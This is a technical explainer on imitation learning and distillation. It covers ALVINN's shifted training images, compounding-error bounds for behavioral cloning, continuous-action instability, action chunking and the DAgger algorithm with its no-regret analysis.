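# What a model learns by imitating a teacher, and how it behaves where the teacher gave no example

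## Teachers, students and the states they visit

Imitation learning trains a model, called the student, to match the actions of a teacher performing a task. The teacher may be a person, a slow piece of software or another model. Engineers use the method for cars, robots and language models. For language models, it is usually called distillation. Training corrects the student only in situations that appear in the data, and if the data come from the teacher performing the task, they include few situations beyond those the teacher encountered.

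Suppose a network learns to steer from footage of one careful driver. The driver stays in the middle of the lane, so the footage has thousands of views from there and none from a car drifting toward the edge of the road. The network therefore has no example of steering back from the edge. Once the network is driving, a slightly wrong steering command is enough to make the car drift this way.

Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University ran into this problem with ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), a small network that steered a converted Chevrolet van. The first version, which Pomerleau described in *ALVINN* in 1988, learned from 1,200 computer-drawn road scenes rather than from a driver. The drawing program had the exact position of the road, so it could compute the correct steering for each scene. Pomerleau planned to train the network on a live human driver, but warned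 that it would need examples of returning to the center of the road after a mistake as well as examples of accurate driving.

Pomerleau carried out the plan soon afterwards in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*. He trained the network while a person drove, using the current camera image as input and the person's current steering direction as the target. Software created the missing views by shifting each image sideways, seven times to the left and seven to the right in steps of 0.25 meters, so that the van appeared to be up to 1.75 meters off its true line. It then adjusted the steering target to correct for each shift. One frame of ordinary driving gave fifteen examples, fourteen of them from positions the van had never occupied. A companion paper, Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, added rotations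 and explained how to calculate the steering target. The right direction for an altered image is the one that brings the van to the point the person was already steering toward, a fixed distance ahead. After about five minutes of training at 4 miles per hour, the network could drive the van at its top speed of 20 miles per hour, including along parts of the road that were absent from training.

Pomerleau had also considered asking the driver to swerve and recover. He dropped the idea partly because someone would have had to switch learning off during each swerve away from the center, or the network would have learned to leave the road too, and partly because swerving in traffic is dangerous.

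The shifted images worked because Pomerleau could predict what the missing views looked like, and simple geometry gave the right action for each. In most tasks, there is no simple way to work out either the missing situations or the right actions for them.

### The vocabulary

A *state* is everything the student or teacher conditions on when it acts. For the later ALVINN, it is a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels. An *action* is what the student or teacher does in a state, such as steering in a particular direction. A *policy* is a rule that assigns each state either an action or a probability for each possible action. The trained network and the human driver are both policies, however they choose their actions. A *rollout* is one complete run of a policy, such as a drive, a game or a generated answer, and the *horizon*, written $T$, is the number of actions in it. *Is Behavior Cloning All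 You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) describes a rollout as a process in which the environment draws an initial state, the policy picks an action, and the environment draws the next state given that state and action. The last two steps repeat until the policy has taken $T$ actions.

Different policies end up in different places. The *state distribution* of a policy records how often each state occurs when that policy is the one acting. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, write $d_\pi^t$ for the distribution of states at step $t$ when policy $\pi$ has chosen all the earlier actions, and average over the steps:

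$$d_\pi = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} d_\pi^t .$$

Now let $\pi^*$ be the teacher and $\pi$ the student, and let $\ell(s,\pi)$ be a loss that measures how badly the student matches the teacher in state $s$. It could be 1 when their actions differ and 0 when they agree, or it could be the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gives to the teacher's action. *Behavioral cloning*, the plainest form of imitation learning, looks for the student that minimizes

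$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi^*}}\big[\ell(s,\pi)\big],$$

the average loss over the teacher's state distribution. In practice the average runs over a finite set of recorded states and actions. What the engineer would like to minimize is

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi}}\big[\ell(s,\pi)\big],$$

the average over the states that the student itself will reach. Only the subscript differs, but the second expression is much harder to work with. The distribution $d_\pi$ shifts whenever the student changes, and the only way to sample from it is to let the student act.

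Ordinary supervised learning doesn't have this problem, because a classifier that mislabels one photograph still receives the same next photograph. A steering network's error changes the next image it receives. Shkurti's lecture slides, *Imitation Learning for Robotics*, classify ALVINN's problem as covariate shift, which means that the test inputs follow a different distribution from the training inputs. The slides also address whether the network was too small or had too little data. Ross and Bagnell tested both explanations in 2010 and found that even a linear policy could do the task well, and that the error on held-out data was close to the error on the training data. So a low loss on new examples of the teacher's driving doesn't guarantee that the student can drive.

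A *visited state* is one that appears in the data on which the student learns to match the teacher. Any other state is *unvisited*. Almost every state is unvisited by this definition, since no two camera images are identical, but the ones that cause trouble are those that differ from everything in the data in some way that matters for the action. ALVINN, for example, drove well on road it had not been trained on. Which states cause trouble depends on how the student generalizes, so the dataset alone is not enough to identify them.

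The definition also refers to the data, so the student has no example of a state the teacher handled expertly if the recording stops before that point. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to carry out tasks at a computer's command line by copying runs of a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, cut off at different lengths. With the first 4,096 tokens of each run (tokens are the words and word fragments that language models read and write), the student succeeded in 78 attempts on a standard set of tasks. With 12,288 tokens, it succeeded in 111. Successes in which the student recovered from an earlier problem rose from 61 to 82, as one would expect if the later parts of a run are where a teacher shows how to recover. The longer cutoff also meant more training text and more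 than three times the training time, so coverage may not account for the whole gain. The gain did not continue at 16,384 tokens, where the student succeeded in 110 attempts.

### The same thing in text

For a language model, the state is the prompt plus all the text so far, and the action is the next token. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) uses these definitions and extends them to tool-using agents, whose state also includes tool outputs and any memory the model can see. For the command-line agents that Dang and colleagues trained, a whole command can be treated as the action. Its log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the cloning loss is the same whether the action is a command or a token.

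Language models fit the teacher-student description even before anyone distills them. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual view that the training corpus is a collection of demonstrations by human experts and that learning to predict it is a form of imitation.

In plain text generation, the environment does little more than add each new token to the end of the old state, so a single odd token can move the student somewhere new. Suppose a teacher works out 17 × 24 by writing that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, and adding them to get 408. A student trained on this solution writes 350 in place of 340. Everything it writes next depends on a text that contains 350, and the teacher's solution doesn't show how to continue from such a text. The student may add 68 and report 418, or it may stop and correct itself, though nothing in this example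 trained it to. Even if it does, the wrong number stays in the state for the rest of the answer, whereas a van that has drifted can return to the middle of the road.

In language models, this mismatch is called *exposure bias*. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) describes it as a model training on reference prefixes (a prefix is the text up to a given point) but generating from prefixes that contain its own predictions.

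### Two ways of reaching an unvisited state

A student can reach a state the teacher never visited through its own errors, as with the drifting car and the 350, or because it is given a prompt, road or task that the data never contained. If a perfect copy of the teacher in the student's place would also have reached that state, the cause is the new situation; otherwise, it is the student's errors.

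The lecture slides *Interactive Imitation Learning* give a three-state example of a student's own mistake leading it away from what the teacher did. The teacher starts in one state, moves to a second and stays there, collecting reward. The student nearly always does the same, but with a small probability it picks the wrong first action and lands in the third state, which is not in the training data. There it happens to choose an action that keeps it in place, so it earns no reward for the rest of the run.

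A student can also end up in states the teacher never visited because of its environment, without making any mistake. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020), a collection of small tasks for diagnosing learning algorithms, includes a simple test of this called InitShift. The task is a branching tree in which the agent goes left or right twice and receives a reward at the end. The teacher starts at the root and always heads for the best endpoint, which is on the right. The student starts one step down the left branch, where it can reach only two endpoints, one better than the other. The demonstrations contain no information about which is better, and more demonstrations of the same kind would not help. Asking a person to compare the two outcomes would provide the missing information.

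In real cases, the environment and the student's own errors can both lead to unfamiliar states. Pomerleau trained ALVINN on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch along its right side. It drove well in that direction but swerved from one side of the road to the other in the opposite direction. When he examined the network, he found only weak detectors for the road itself. It steered mostly by the position of the ditch, which was now on the left. The reversed view came from the environment, since a perfect copy of the driver would have faced it too, but the swerving then took the van to further positions that were due to the student alone. Shifting the training images sideways could not have supplied the missing view, because the ditch stays on the right in every shifted copy. Chance events also count as part of the environment's contribution, and *Data Quality in Imitation Learning* (2023)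 points out that system noise and the student's errors can compound during a run.

Closer imitation helps with states that a student reaches through its own errors. A student that matched the teacher exactly in every state the teacher can reach would never stray by its own doing, but it would still lack guidance on a wholly new kind of prompt. Letting the student act and asking the teacher what the student should have done has a similar limit. This method, used in the robotics algorithm DAgger and in on-policy distillation for language models, finds the states that the student's errors lead to from the starting points in the training set, but not starting points that nobody thought to include.

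### Properties that should hold everywhere

An *alignment property* is a disposition that one wants a model to have on all inputs, such as refusing dangerous requests or not deceiving its users. For ordinary competence, a good average can be enough. A translation model is still useful if it occasionally writes a clumsy sentence. But if a model refuses 999 out of 1,000 ways of asking for help with a weapon, someone who wants that help can search for the one that works. Honesty is an even clearer case, because a model that tells the truth except where nobody can check lacks the property entirely.

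The cloning objective is an average over one distribution of states, while an alignment property is a claim that the policy's action is acceptable in every state. A low average is evidence for that claim on states like those in the data. In other states, the claim depends on how the student generalizes. No developer can check every state, for the teacher or the student, so people rely on tests and on whatever reasons they have to think the tested inputs are representative. But users choose the prompts, and some deliberately look for exceptions, so the student can be expected to encounter states unlike those in the data.

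Developers often train one model to imitate another because the student takes less computation to run. In control engineering, the teacher may be a program that solves an optimization problem before every move. A network that imitates it is often much faster and takes the same time at every step, and *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) gives this as a core motivation for such copying. Language-model developers likewise distill large models into small ones. They also use distillation to repair a model after quantization, which stores its parameters in fewer bits and tends to damage its reasoning. Song and Zheng list uses that don't depend on making the model smaller, such as merging several specialists into one student and teaching a model behavior that at first required extra text in the prompt. They add that a student trained on good specialists does not automatically keep all their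 strengths. Sriraman and colleagues point to a successful use of distillation in which the student has the same architecture as the teacher, and the teacher has already been trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and reward.

Each of these cases may involve an *overseen model*, whose behavior somebody has checked, and a *derived model*, which is produced from it by imitation or distillation. A developer who distills to save money may also be tempted to save on testing the derived model, and so release it based on tests of the overseen model.

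## How copying errors grow with the length of a task

In states the teacher visits, a student might choose the teacher's action 999 times out of 1,000. Whether that is good enough depends on how many actions the task takes and what happens after a wrong one. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), Ross and Bagnell proved that the gap between the student's performance and the teacher's can grow with the square of the number of steps. Foster, Block and Misra proved in 2024 that, under certain conditions, the gap need not grow with the number of steps. Both results apply to behavioral cloning and differ mainly in their assumptions.

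### The quadratic bound

Suppose that each step of a task costs between 0 and 1, and write $J(\pi)$ for the total cost that a policy $\pi$ can expect over $T$ steps. Let $\hat\pi$ be the trained student and $\pi^*$ the teacher. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the student's action differs from the teacher's, averaged over the steps of the teacher's own runs. Ross and Bagnell's bound is

$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\epsilon .$$

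To prove it, follow the teacher through a run and check at each state what the student would have done. Let $\epsilon_t$ be the probability of a different action at step $t$, so that the $\epsilon_t$ add up to $T\epsilon$. Now let the student act, with the same chance events in the environment. Until its first different action, it passes through exactly the states that the teacher would have reached, so the probability that it first departs at step $t$ is at most $\epsilon_t$. After that the proof assumes nothing about the student. At worst it pays the full cost of 1 on that step and on every later one, $T-t+1$ steps in all, where the teacher would have paid nothing. Therefore

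$$J(\hat\pi)-J(\pi^*)\le\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t\,(T-t+1)\le T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t=T^2\epsilon .$$

One factor of $T$ comes from the number of chances to make a mistake, and the other from the number of steps a single mistake can spoil.

The sum is smaller if errors are spread evenly over the run. Bagnell, Duisterhof and colleagues (2025), in *DAgger & Covariate Shift in IL*, count the steps that remain after each mistake and get $\epsilon T(T-1)/2$, which is about half of $\epsilon T^2$ but still quadratic. The bound has to allow for the full $\epsilon T^2$ because $\epsilon$ is an average that doesn't specify when the errors happen, and they may all come at the start.

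Janson (2024), in *Imitation Learning & Behavioral Cloning*, works out such a case with the three-state task from the previous section, with a reward of 1 for each step in the state where the teacher settles. The task lasts 100 steps, and the student's error averages 0.001 per step. All of that error is in the first move, which the student gets wrong with probability 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. If the first move is right, the student collects 99, the same as the teacher. If it is wrong, the student gets no reward for the rest of the task. Its expected loss is therefore 0.1 × 99 = 9.9, just under the bound of 10. If each error had lost only one step's reward and had not affected the next state, the expected loss would have been 100 × 0.001 = 0.1.

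Mistakes don't have to be permanent for the growth to be quadratic. Ross and colleagues cite an example that Kääriäinen published in 2006, in which each output in a sequence depends on the one before. Suppose the student should keep repeating a binary digit but flips it with probability $\epsilon$ at each step. One flip makes every later digit wrong until another flip happens to put it right. Kääriäinen's formula for the expected number of mistakes,

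$$\frac{T}{2}-\frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{T+1}}{4\epsilon}+\frac12 ,$$

fits this student exactly. With the same 100 steps and error of 0.001, it comes to about 4.7. The growth is quadratic only while $T\epsilon$ is small. Over a very long sequence the student is wrong half the time, and the count grows in proportion to $T$.

Both examples are designed to be bad cases. On an open road, a driver who has drifted can return to the lane within a few steps, but a cloned student isn't guaranteed to recover even where recovery is possible. Whether the teacher could recover this way also determines how much it helps to ask the teacher about the student's own states. The bound is also uninformative once $\epsilon$ reaches $1/T$, because total cost can't exceed $T$ anyway. For a task of 1,000 steps, that is an error rate of one in a thousand.

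### Counting errors by the rollout

Foster and colleagues start from the amount of training data. The teacher provides $n$ complete rollouts. The student can become any policy in a finite set $\Pi$, and training picks the one that minimizes the log loss, which means that it gives the recorded actions the highest total log-probability:

$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi(a_t^i\mid s_t^i),$$

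where $s_t^i$ and $a_t^i$ are the state and action at step $t$ of rollout $i$. Each policy also gives a probability $P^\pi(\tau)$ to a whole rollout $\tau$. This is the product of the policy's probabilities for the actions and the environment's probabilities for the states. The environment's factors are the same for every policy, so the policy that maximizes the sum also makes the recorded rollouts, taken whole, as probable as possible.

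The theorem measures the gap between student and teacher with the squared Hellinger distance between their distributions over rollouts,

$$D_H^2(P,Q)=\sum_\tau\Big(\sqrt{P(\tau)}-\sqrt{Q(\tau)}\Big)^2 .$$

It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 2 when they have no rollout in common. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$D_H^2\big(P^{\hat\pi},P^{\pi^*}\big)\le\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

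Here $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the set, and $\delta$ is the accepted probability that the recorded rollouts are a misleading sample.

The proof is a standard maximum-likelihood argument. For any candidate policy $\pi$, the ratio $\sqrt{P^{\pi}(\tau)/P^{\pi^*}(\tau)}$ averages at most $1-D_H^2/2$ over rollouts $\tau$ from the teacher, where $D_H^2$ is the candidate's distance from the teacher. The product of this ratio over $n$ independent rollouts therefore averages at most $e^{-nD_H^2/2}$. A positive quantity exceeds its average by a factor of $|\Pi|/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta/|\Pi|$, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ none of the $|\Pi|$ candidates' products exceeds its average by that factor. Training chose a student that makes the data at least as probable as every other candidate does, including the teacher's own policy, so the student's product is at least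 1. Hence $1\le(|\Pi|/\delta)\,e^{-nD_H^2/2}$ for the student, which rearranges to the bound.

The step from distance to reward is short when the teacher is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in a given state. Let $p$ be the probability that a rollout of the student contains at least one action the teacher would not have taken. The teacher never produces such a rollout, so each one adds its full probability under the student to the sum that defines $D_H^2$. It follows that $p\le D_H^2$. The teacher produces every other rollout at least as often as the student does, so the student can lose reward only by departing from the teacher. If the total reward of a rollout lies between 0 and $R$, the expected loss is at most

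$$R\,p\;\le\;R\,D_H^2\;\le\;\frac{2R\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

and $T$ appears nowhere. With a million candidate policies, 1,000 rollouts and $\delta=0.05$, at most 3.4% of the student's rollouts depart from the teacher at any point, whether a rollout has ten steps or ten thousand. The same figure limits how often the student does anything that the teacher never does, including anything harmful.

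The guarantee has conditions:

- The teacher's policy must be in $\Pi$. Otherwise the student's product need not reach 1, and the argument breaks down.
- The student must use the same parameters at every step. If it had a separate policy for each step, with $m$ candidates each, $\Pi$ would contain $m^T$ combinations. Then $\log|\Pi|$ would equal $T\log m$, and the length of the task would be back in the bound.
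- $R$ must not grow with $T$. It stays at 1 for a mathematics problem whose answer is simply right or wrong. If every step can earn a reward of 1, then $R=T$ and the bound grows in proportion to the length, which is the form that Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, give it.

If the teacher chooses its actions at random, as a language model does when it samples tokens, the bound on the loss still doesn't depend explicitly on $T$. But it shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$, so halving it takes four times as many rollouts.

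The theorem's numerical bound is not usable for a large network. A model with 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each can be any of $2^{128\text{ billion}}$ policies, so the bound drops below 1 only after more than 170 billion rollouts. The theorem's result about how error depends on task length still applies.

### When cloning is enough

Both results describe the three-state student correctly. Its error per step is 0.001, its error per rollout is 0.1, and it loses 0.1 times the 99 units of reward at stake. Ross and Bagnell take the error per step as given, so they must multiply by $T$ to cover every step where the first departure could occur. Foster and colleagues bound the error per rollout directly from the data.

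They can do this because log loss heavily penalizes such a student. Suppose the teacher makes the right first move in all 100 recorded runs. A student that gets it wrong one time in ten gives those 100 moves a combined probability of $0.9^{100}$, about 0.00003, while the teacher's own policy gives them a probability of 1, so training would choose the better policy if it were available. The number of rollouts limits $p$ regardless of the task's length, so $\epsilon$ changes with the length. For a student that errs only on the first move, $\epsilon$ is $p/T$, which falls as $T$ grows.

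A developer who knows only the accuracy per step should therefore multiply the error rate per step by the number of steps. If the result is far below 1, most rollouts will contain no departure from the teacher, and cloning is enough wherever an occasional complete failure is tolerable. If it is close to 1 or above, accuracy on the teacher's states gives no assurance that the student will do well over the whole task, and the developer has to run the student to find out. The log-loss theorem gives a reason to expect better than the worst case if the student could in principle match the teacher exactly, there are enough complete rollouts to train on, and the student will start from the same kinds of situation as the teacher did.

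The first proviso often fails, because a small model usually can't reproduce a large one. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that when a student can't represent the teacher's policy, next-token prediction can amplify the unavoidable mismatch by a factor proportional to the length of the sequence. No efficient change to the training method is likely to do much better in the worst case. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports experiments in which the error of cloning grew strongly with the length of the task, while that of DAgger grew less. Earlier experiments on similar tasks, with students that could represent their teachers, had found little growth. The comparison suggests that a poor fit between student and teacher matters more than a shortage of data, although the two sets of experiments also differed in other ways.

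In a direct reply to Foster and colleagues, Sriraman and colleagues study a student that has a flawed teacher but is supposed to match a better one. At each step the teacher follows a good policy with probability $1-\eta$ and otherwise acts according to some noise distribution. If the student has only recorded rollouts, the number it needs to match the good policy may grow like $(1-\eta)^{-T}$, even if it knows the noise distribution exactly. For $\eta=0.1$ and 100 steps, only about one rollout in 38,000 is free of noise, so the data contain very little about what the good policy does late in an undisturbed run. If the student can query the noisy teacher on its own states, the number of rounds it needs grows only polynomially with $T$. These results are consistent with the earlier theorem, which guarantees a close copy of the noisy teacher, not of the good policy.

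Their experiments tested both situations. In the first task, small transformers added 31 numbers modulo 7 and wrote out the intermediate sums. With a clean teacher, the students learned faster by cloning than by any other method. In the noisy version, each token had a 20% chance of being corrupted, and everything after the first error was noise. Students trained by cloning learned nothing, even after more than a million rollouts. A method that queried the same noisy teacher about the student's own most probable answers reached perfect accuracy. In the second task, a model with 270 million parameters learned grade-school mathematics from one with a billion. Even with no added noise, cloning did substantially worse than training on the student's own text, as one would expect if the small model can't fully represent the large one.

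### Steering angles and other continuous actions

So far, actions have come from a finite list, as tokens do, but a steering angle can be any real number. If the teacher steers 3.127 degrees, a very good student may steer 3.128. A loss that only checks whether two actions are equal counts this as a complete failure, and the Hellinger distance between two deterministic policies that never quite agree is at its maximum of 2, so the guarantees above no longer give a useful bound. The natural replacement is the distance between the two actions, which a student can make very small on the teacher's states.

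Small distances can still grow into large ones, even in strongly stable systems. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved this in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*. In the systems they study, the effect of any push shrinks by a constant factor at every step, both when the system is left alone and when the teacher is in control. The teacher is deterministic and responds smoothly to changes in the state. The students are smooth and have no memory, and any randomness is the same in every state. For some problems, such a student can reduce its error on the teacher's states to a small $\epsilon_n$, yet every learning algorithm that returns such a student risks an execution error of order $1.05^T\epsilon_n$, up to a ceiling. The multiplier $1.05^T$ is about 130 at 100 steps and about 17,000 at 200.

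The proof uses two systems that the student can't tell apart. Near the origin, the state has two relevant coordinates, $x$ and $y$, and the recorded runs there all have $x=0$. The two systems and their teachers behave identically on that line but differently off it. Suppose the student has copied the teachers' response to $y$. For one choice of constants, each step then multiplies any drift in $x$ by $1.5+a$ in one system and by $-0.875+a$ in the other, where $a$ is how strongly the student reacts to $x$. The first teacher uses $a=-1.5$ and the second uses $a=0.875$, so each cancels the drift in one step. The student has no evidence for choosing $a$. The two multipliers always differ by 2.375, so at least one has an absolute value of 1.1875 or more, and in that system the drift grows by at least about 19% per step.

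Both systems are stable when left alone, so a student could safely do nothing, but it would then fail to imitate the teachers' response to $y$. In the first system, copying that response cancels the influence of $y$ on $x$ that kept the system stable. The initial drift comes from other runs, which start in a separate region where the right action is a complicated function that the student can learn only approximately. A tiny error there leaves $x$ slightly off zero at the next step.

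The result holds however the student uses the recordings, so it also covers offline reinforcement learning and methods that first infer the teacher's goals. If the system can be unstable without the teacher's control, the multiplier can reach $2^T$ for any kind of student, even one with memory, if the state has enough dimensions (43 is enough for 100 steps).

When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated their stable construction, ordinary cloning got worse at the task as training went on, even though its loss on held-out teacher data kept falling. By the end, taking random actions or no action at all produced smaller errors than any trained policy. So even with plenty of data, a policy with lower held-out loss can be worse at the task.

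Plain cloning avoids the exponential growth if the teacher's runs cover enough of the space around the usual path, because the student then sees which corrections work. Pomerleau's shifted images gave ALVINN examples of this kind. Knowing how the system responds would also help, because a developer could then accept only policies that keep it stable. In the simulations, policies whose randomness can vary with the state did better than ordinary cloning, and better still when they committed to several actions at a time.

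Many robot models divide the range of actions into bins, which makes log loss usable again, but the rounding introduces an error that more data cannot remove. Cao and Xie proved that the effect of this error grows only polynomially with the horizon if the system is stable and the binned policy is smooth in a probabilistic sense, meaning that in two nearby states it is likely to choose the same action, or one within a small tolerance. The usual notion of smoothness, that nearby states get nearby actions, is too weak, because a student and a teacher that both satisfy it can still diverge exponentially fast, as in the 2025 result.

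Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, studied action chunking, in which a student predicts several actions from one observation and carries them out without looking again. In their worst case, a student that looks at every step can multiply its error by $2^T$ over $T$ steps. With chunks of $k$ actions, the multiplier is at most of order $(k+1)^{T/k}$, provided that the student predicts the teacher accurately over the whole chunk. For 100 steps and chunks of 25, that is about 460,000 instead of $10^{30}$. Chunking helps because the student acts on older observations, made when its errors had had less time to build up. A common explanation is that chunks leave fewer decisions to get wrong, but a student that makes a decision at every step, using an observation from $k$ steps earlier, has the same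 bound.

On 90 simulated tasks for a robot arm, with 50 human demonstrations each, the ordinary student succeeded 68.9% of the time, the chunked student 89.2% and the delayed student 94.0%. On a harder task that involves hanging up a tool, the delayed student scored 51.6%, above the ordinary student's 28.0% but below the chunked student's 75.2%. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to an averaging effect, since a chunked policy learns to predict each action from many different delays. Picking the delay at random at each step brought the delayed student's score to 71.8%.

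Part of the advantage on these tasks comes from handling pauses in the demonstrations, not from limiting accumulated errors. When people open a drawer by remote control, they stop briefly at the handle before they pull. The camera image hardly changes during the pause, so a student that sees only the current image cannot learn to wait a fixed number of steps and then move. It can only move with some probability at each step. More demonstrations would not help, because no policy in the student's class can match the teacher's.

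## DAgger: asking the teacher about the student's own states

In behavioral cloning, the student trains only on the actions the teacher took in states the teacher reached. DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which Ross and colleagues proposed in 2011, adds the teacher's actions for states the student reaches to the training data.

### The algorithm

DAgger starts with an empty pool of data and an arbitrary first student $\hat\pi_1$. Round $i$ has five steps:

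1. Form a mixed policy $\pi_i=\beta_i\pi^*+(1-\beta_i)\hat\pi_i$, which at each step takes the teacher's action with probability $\beta_i$ and the student's action otherwise.
2. Run the mixed policy for one or more rollouts and record every state it reaches.
3. Ask the teacher for its action in each of those states, whichever action the mixed policy took there.
4. Add these pairs of states and teacher actions to the pool.
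5. Train the next student, $\hat\pi_{i+1}$, on the whole pool.

After $N$ rounds, the developer keeps the student that does best in validation. If a car drifts toward the edge of the road in step 2, the teacher labels that state "steer back" in step 3, even though the car did not steer back. The pool then contains the example that was missing from the careful driver's footage.

Developers usually set $\beta_1=1$, which makes the first round ordinary cloning. In later rounds, letting the teacher take some of the actions keeps a poor early student from filling the pool with states that a better one would never reach. But the teacher's share has to shrink toward zero. In a 100-step task, the teacher is likely to act at least once per rollout until $\beta_i$ falls below about 1/100, which happens in round 8 if $\beta_i$ halves every round. The simplest version drops the teacher's share to zero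 after the first round.

Step 5 uses the old data as well as the new because each batch covers only the latest student's mistakes. A student trained only on states near the right edge could forget how to drive in the middle of the lane, and the next student, trained only on the states that one reached, could forget something else. As the pool grows, each new batch makes up a smaller fraction of it, so successive students differ less and less.

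### The no-regret argument

Each student learns from states that earlier policies reached, so it isn't obvious that any of them will do well on the states it reaches itself. The proof that one of them does uses online learning, the study of repeated choices made before their consequences are known. In each round, a learner makes a choice and then sees a loss function, which assigns a loss to that choice. The learner's *regret* is its average loss minus the average loss of the single choice that would have been best over all the rounds. A *no-regret* algorithm is one whose regret falls to zero as the rounds go on, even if an adversary picks the loss functions.

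In DAgger, the choice is a student. Without mixing, the loss function for round $i$ is the average disagreement with the teacher over the states that student $i$ reaches:

$$\ell_i(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\hat\pi_i}}[\ell(s,\pi)].$$

The loss that student $i$ pays is $\ell_i(\hat\pi_i)$, its disagreement with the teacher on its own states, which is what the engineer wanted to minimize all along. Let $\epsilon_N$ be the average loss of the single policy that best fits the states from all $N$ rounds, and let $\gamma_N$ be a bound on the regret. Then

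$$\min_i\,\ell_i(\hat\pi_i)\;\le\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ell_i(\hat\pi_i)\;\le\;\epsilon_N+\gamma_N .$$

The first inequality holds because the best student is at least as good as the average one, and the second is the definition of regret. So if the regret is small, at least one student matches the teacher on the student's own states about as well as a single policy can match the teacher on the pool.

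We still need to show that training on the whole pool has low regret. In online learning, this strategy is called *follow-the-leader* because it always picks whatever would have been best so far. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) illustrates it with a game in which the player guesses a number between 0 and 1 each round and the loss is the squared error. Follow-the-leader guesses the average of the past numbers. A new number moves an average of $n$ numbers by at most about $1/n$, so the total regret over $N$ rounds grows only like $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots$, or roughly $\log N$, and the regret per round shrinks like $(\log N)/N$. The same holds for any strongly convex loss, meaning one that curves upward everywhere at least as much as some fixed parabola.

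Without that curvature, the leader can change sharply from one round to the next. *No-Regret Dynamics in the Fenchel Game* (2021) points out that with linear losses, total regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Suppose the choice is a number $x$ between −1 and 1 and the losses are $x/2$, then $-x$, $x$, $-x$ and so on. From the second round on, the leader is always at the end of the range where the loss is 1, while $x=0$ would have a loss of 0. The training loss of a neural network is not convex in its weights, so the proof doesn't cover DAgger with a neural network unless another argument bounds the regret.

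Low regret also helps little if $\epsilon_N$ is large. In *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016) simulated a robot that is four times heavier in one region than in another. The teacher uses a different linear rule in each region, but the student has to use a single linear rule for both. The teacher's runs stay in the first region, so cloning converges to the teacher's performance. Under DAgger, early students stray into the second region, so every later student has to fit both rules at once, and DAgger never converges to the teacher's performance.

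### What one mistake can cost

To relate disagreement to cost, let $u$ be the most that one departure from the teacher's action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes every later action. Let $\epsilon$ now be the student's probability of disagreeing with the teacher, averaged over the student's own states, and $\epsilon_t$ be that probability at step $t$.

Write $\pi_{1:t}$ for the policy that lets the student act for the first $t$ steps and the teacher for the rest. Then $\pi_{1:0}$ is the teacher, $\pi_{1:T}$ is the student, and the gap between them is a sum of small changes:

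$$J(\hat\pi)-J(\pi^*)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[J(\pi_{1:t})-J(\pi_{1:t-1})\big]\le\sum_{t=1}^{T}u\,\epsilon_t=uT\epsilon .$$

The two policies in each bracket differ only in who acts at step $t$. The student has chosen every earlier action in both, and the teacher chooses every later one. If student and teacher agree at step $t$, the difference is zero, and if they disagree it is at most $u$. Unlike the proof of the quadratic bound, this sum counts each mistake at the step where it happens, so a mistake adds only the damage that the teacher could not repair from there. With unlimited rollouts in each round, DAgger achieves this bound, with $\epsilon_N$ in place of $\epsilon$ and plus a constant, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$.

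The three-state task shows how much the student's loss depends on $u$. The student got the first move wrong 10% of the time and lost 9.9 units of reward on average. Suppose that one correct action leads from the third state to the rewarding one. A teacher who took over after the wrong move would then lose one step's reward, so $u=1$. The student never sees that action under cloning, but in DAgger's second round about one rollout in ten reaches the third state, and the teacher labels it. A student that has learned the way back, but still gets the first move wrong 10% of the time, loses 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 on average. The bound gives the same figure, $1\times100\times0.001$.

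Suppose the third state has no exit. Then $u=99$, the bound is $99\times100\times0.001=9.9$, and the student still loses the full 9.9. Labels for the third state are useless. Only the label for the first move helps, and an ordinary demonstration already includes it.

Between these extremes, *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) gives a bound of order $kT\epsilon$ for DAgger when recovery takes $k$ steps, while cloning can still reach $T^2\epsilon$. Every method can reach $T^2\epsilon$ if recovery is impossible. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a worst-case lower bound that also applies to a learner that sees the teacher's action in every state it visits. According to *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021), this bound grows with the square of the task's length.

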